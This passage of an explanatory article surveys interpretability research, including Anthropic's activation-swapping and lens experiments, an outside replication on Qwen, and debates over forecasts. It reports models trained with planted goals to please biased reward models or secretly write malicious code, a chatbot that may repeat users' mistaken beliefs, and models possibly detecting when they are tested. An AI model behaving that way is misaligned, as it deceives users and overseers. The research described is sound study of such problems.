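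They also edited the model's activations. Each word has a direction in activation space, so a researcher can measure how far an activation points along "Spanish" and along "French" and swap the two values, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. After this swap on a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French and gave the franc as the country's currency before the euro, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model uses these representations for reporting and flexible reasoning, but not for more automatic processing.

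The lens also picked up goals planted in models through training. It listed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. It is limited to concepts that fit in a single token, and the researchers say it captures the underlying structure only approximately. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, its lists are mostly noise.

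Anthropic invited outside experts to respond. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a partial replication by Nanda and two of his students, who used Alibaba's open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept to change what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
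| Asking the model to think of something during another task | Moderate success |
| Finding and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Swapping the middle step of a two-step fact | Worked, but swapping the final answer worked better |
| Planning in poetry, and arithmetic in several steps | Failed |

The fourth result suggests that experiments like the Dallas one can mislead. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" are similar, patching "France" would also partly patch "Paris", and the answer could change even if the model never used France as a step. Nanda thinks the original paper ruled this out for Claude, where swapping the middle step was much more effective at the relevant layers. He suspects that the two-step questions Qwen could answer were too easy to be a good test, and that the failures on poetry and arithmetic may be due to a weaker model or a mistake in his team's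 experiments.

Nanda calls the paper fantastic and says its evidence for a kind of working memory is overwhelming. He is more cautious about using the lens in audits. He expects it to suggest explanations that investigators hadn't thought of, but also to miss some important things and raise many false alarms. He wouldn't be surprised if it didn't help in a given investigation, and says basically no existing interpretability technique can reliably flag everything important.

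### How the forecasts have held up

Amodei's forecast rests mainly on the attribution graphs and the audit exercise. In April 2025 he said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, which he compared to an MRI scan. He also set Anthropic the goal of being able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

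He worried that this would be too late, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. So he wanted more researchers in the field, and export controls on chips to gain a year or two. Even the leading optimist about interpretability didn't claim that it was sure to advance enough before such systems arrived.

The 2027 deadline has not yet passed. The methods have improved somewhat since the goal was set, but they are still far from reliable. An automated investigator still did best without examining the model's internals, and Nanda, who admires Anthropic's newest tool, expects it to be wrong often. Amodei also thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, while Anthropic had found about 30 million features. I would be surprised if the company met the 2027 goal for its strongest models.

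Hendrycks and Hiscott drew the opposite conclusion in their AI Frontiers commentary a month after Amodei's essay. They listed methods that had caused excitement and then disappointed. One was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. A 2020 study set some of a network's layers to random values and found that the maps barely changed, so they couldn't have been showing what the network had learned. Hendrycks and Hiscott also listed feature visualisation, the Chinchilla study and sparse autoencoders. They called the returns "roughly nonexistent" and argued that the field should get fewer resources.

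Hendrycks and Hiscott's examples are sound, but their conclusion was too strong even when they wrote it. The Texas swap and the suppression of the planted goal, both from March 2025, were already returns of a sort. Their argument about usefulness is stronger, because most of the practical successes come from methods that, like the alternative they prefer, use full access to the network without explaining much about it.

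Nanda has changed his mind the most. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in 2025, summarised his view as "probably dead" for the most ambitious version of the field. According to excerpts in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, this is because Nanda used to hope researchers would understand so much of a model that the remainder would be too small to contain any deception. He no longer expects interpretability to provide that guarantee, and he doubts anything else can. He also said this was no reason to scale down investment massively.

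Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how his team then moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that matter for safety, measuring progress on concrete tasks. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, pointed to Anthropic's work on whether Claude could tell that it was being tested. In that work, simple steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, had worked better than more complicated methods.

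The 2026 results have made Nanda more enthusiastic about one tool but have not restored his earlier hope. He wants to replicate the Jacobian lens on Gemini and describes it as comparable to sparse autoencoders, which he considers useful but flawed. He notes that in the auditing tests Anthropic reported, the lens was moderately better than autoencoders in some settings and took far fewer resources to build.

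Marks never shared the old hope, so the disappointing results changed his view less. He argued that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. He attributes only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems nobody anticipated. He thinks most of the rest comes from cases where people know what they are worried about but can't produce examples that distinguish it from innocent behaviour.

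The chatbot that might be repeating its user's beliefs is a case like this. Prompts from mistaken users would expose it, but only on questions where somebody knows the user is mistaken. On harder questions, people may have to look at which part of the model produced the answer. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise often if researchers put as much effort into making examples as into interpretability. Neither participant had data on how common such cases are.

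### Comparing two sciences

It is hard to tell from the record whether the study of neural networks has moved faster than biology. Network researchers have done in minutes what neuroscientists can hardly do at all, but there is no common measure of understanding, and the two fields differ in ways that distort any comparison.

The two fields differ in size. Wiblin describes the study of neural networks as growing from a handful of people to hundreds in about five years. If the number rose steadily from 10 to 300, that comes to about 775 person-years of work. The Human Brain Project alone involved around 500 scientists for a decade, or up to 5,000 person-years, though many of them presumably had other projects. Progress in the study of networks therefore looks much faster relative to the work put in than relative to the time elapsed. On the other hand, companies have supplied its researchers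 with enormous amounts of computing, and the language models they study became available only recently.

Applying the hardest of the tests only to interpretability is also unfair, because neuroscience would probably fail it. Asking people what they will do tomorrow, or watching what they usually do, predicts their behavior better than scanning their brains, yet nobody concludes that neuroscientists have learned nothing. Interpretability researchers face the test because people want to use their results to make AI systems safe, and for that purpose a failure matters however good the science is.

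Neural network researchers also began with ideas that neuroscientists had developed over decades, such as looking for cells that respond to a particular concept, and they took sparse autoencoders from signal processing. A new field that starts with many borrowed ideas should move quickly at first, however well it can observe what it studies, but it may slow down when it runs out of ideas to borrow.

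The July 2026 paper clearly borrows from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processors working separately, and that a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared space that all of them can read. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in 1988. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache later developed a version based on neurons, and Anthropic's team took its list of properties to test for from that version. Dehaene and Naccache say that the swapping experiment "remains a dream for neuroscientists".

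They saw drafts of the paper from late May 2026 and pointed out a missing property. In people, a faint image either enters awareness or doesn't, with little in between, and the draft hadn't shown anything like this in the model. Before the paper came out in early July, the team added an analysis showing that when the evidence was ambiguous, early layers represented the ambiguity and later layers switched abruptly to one interpretation. The team also found that holding a concept in mind made the model somewhat worse at arithmetic, as the theory would suggest. Those experiments took a few weeks at most, but they were based on a theory that psychologists and neuroscientists had been developing for almost forty years.
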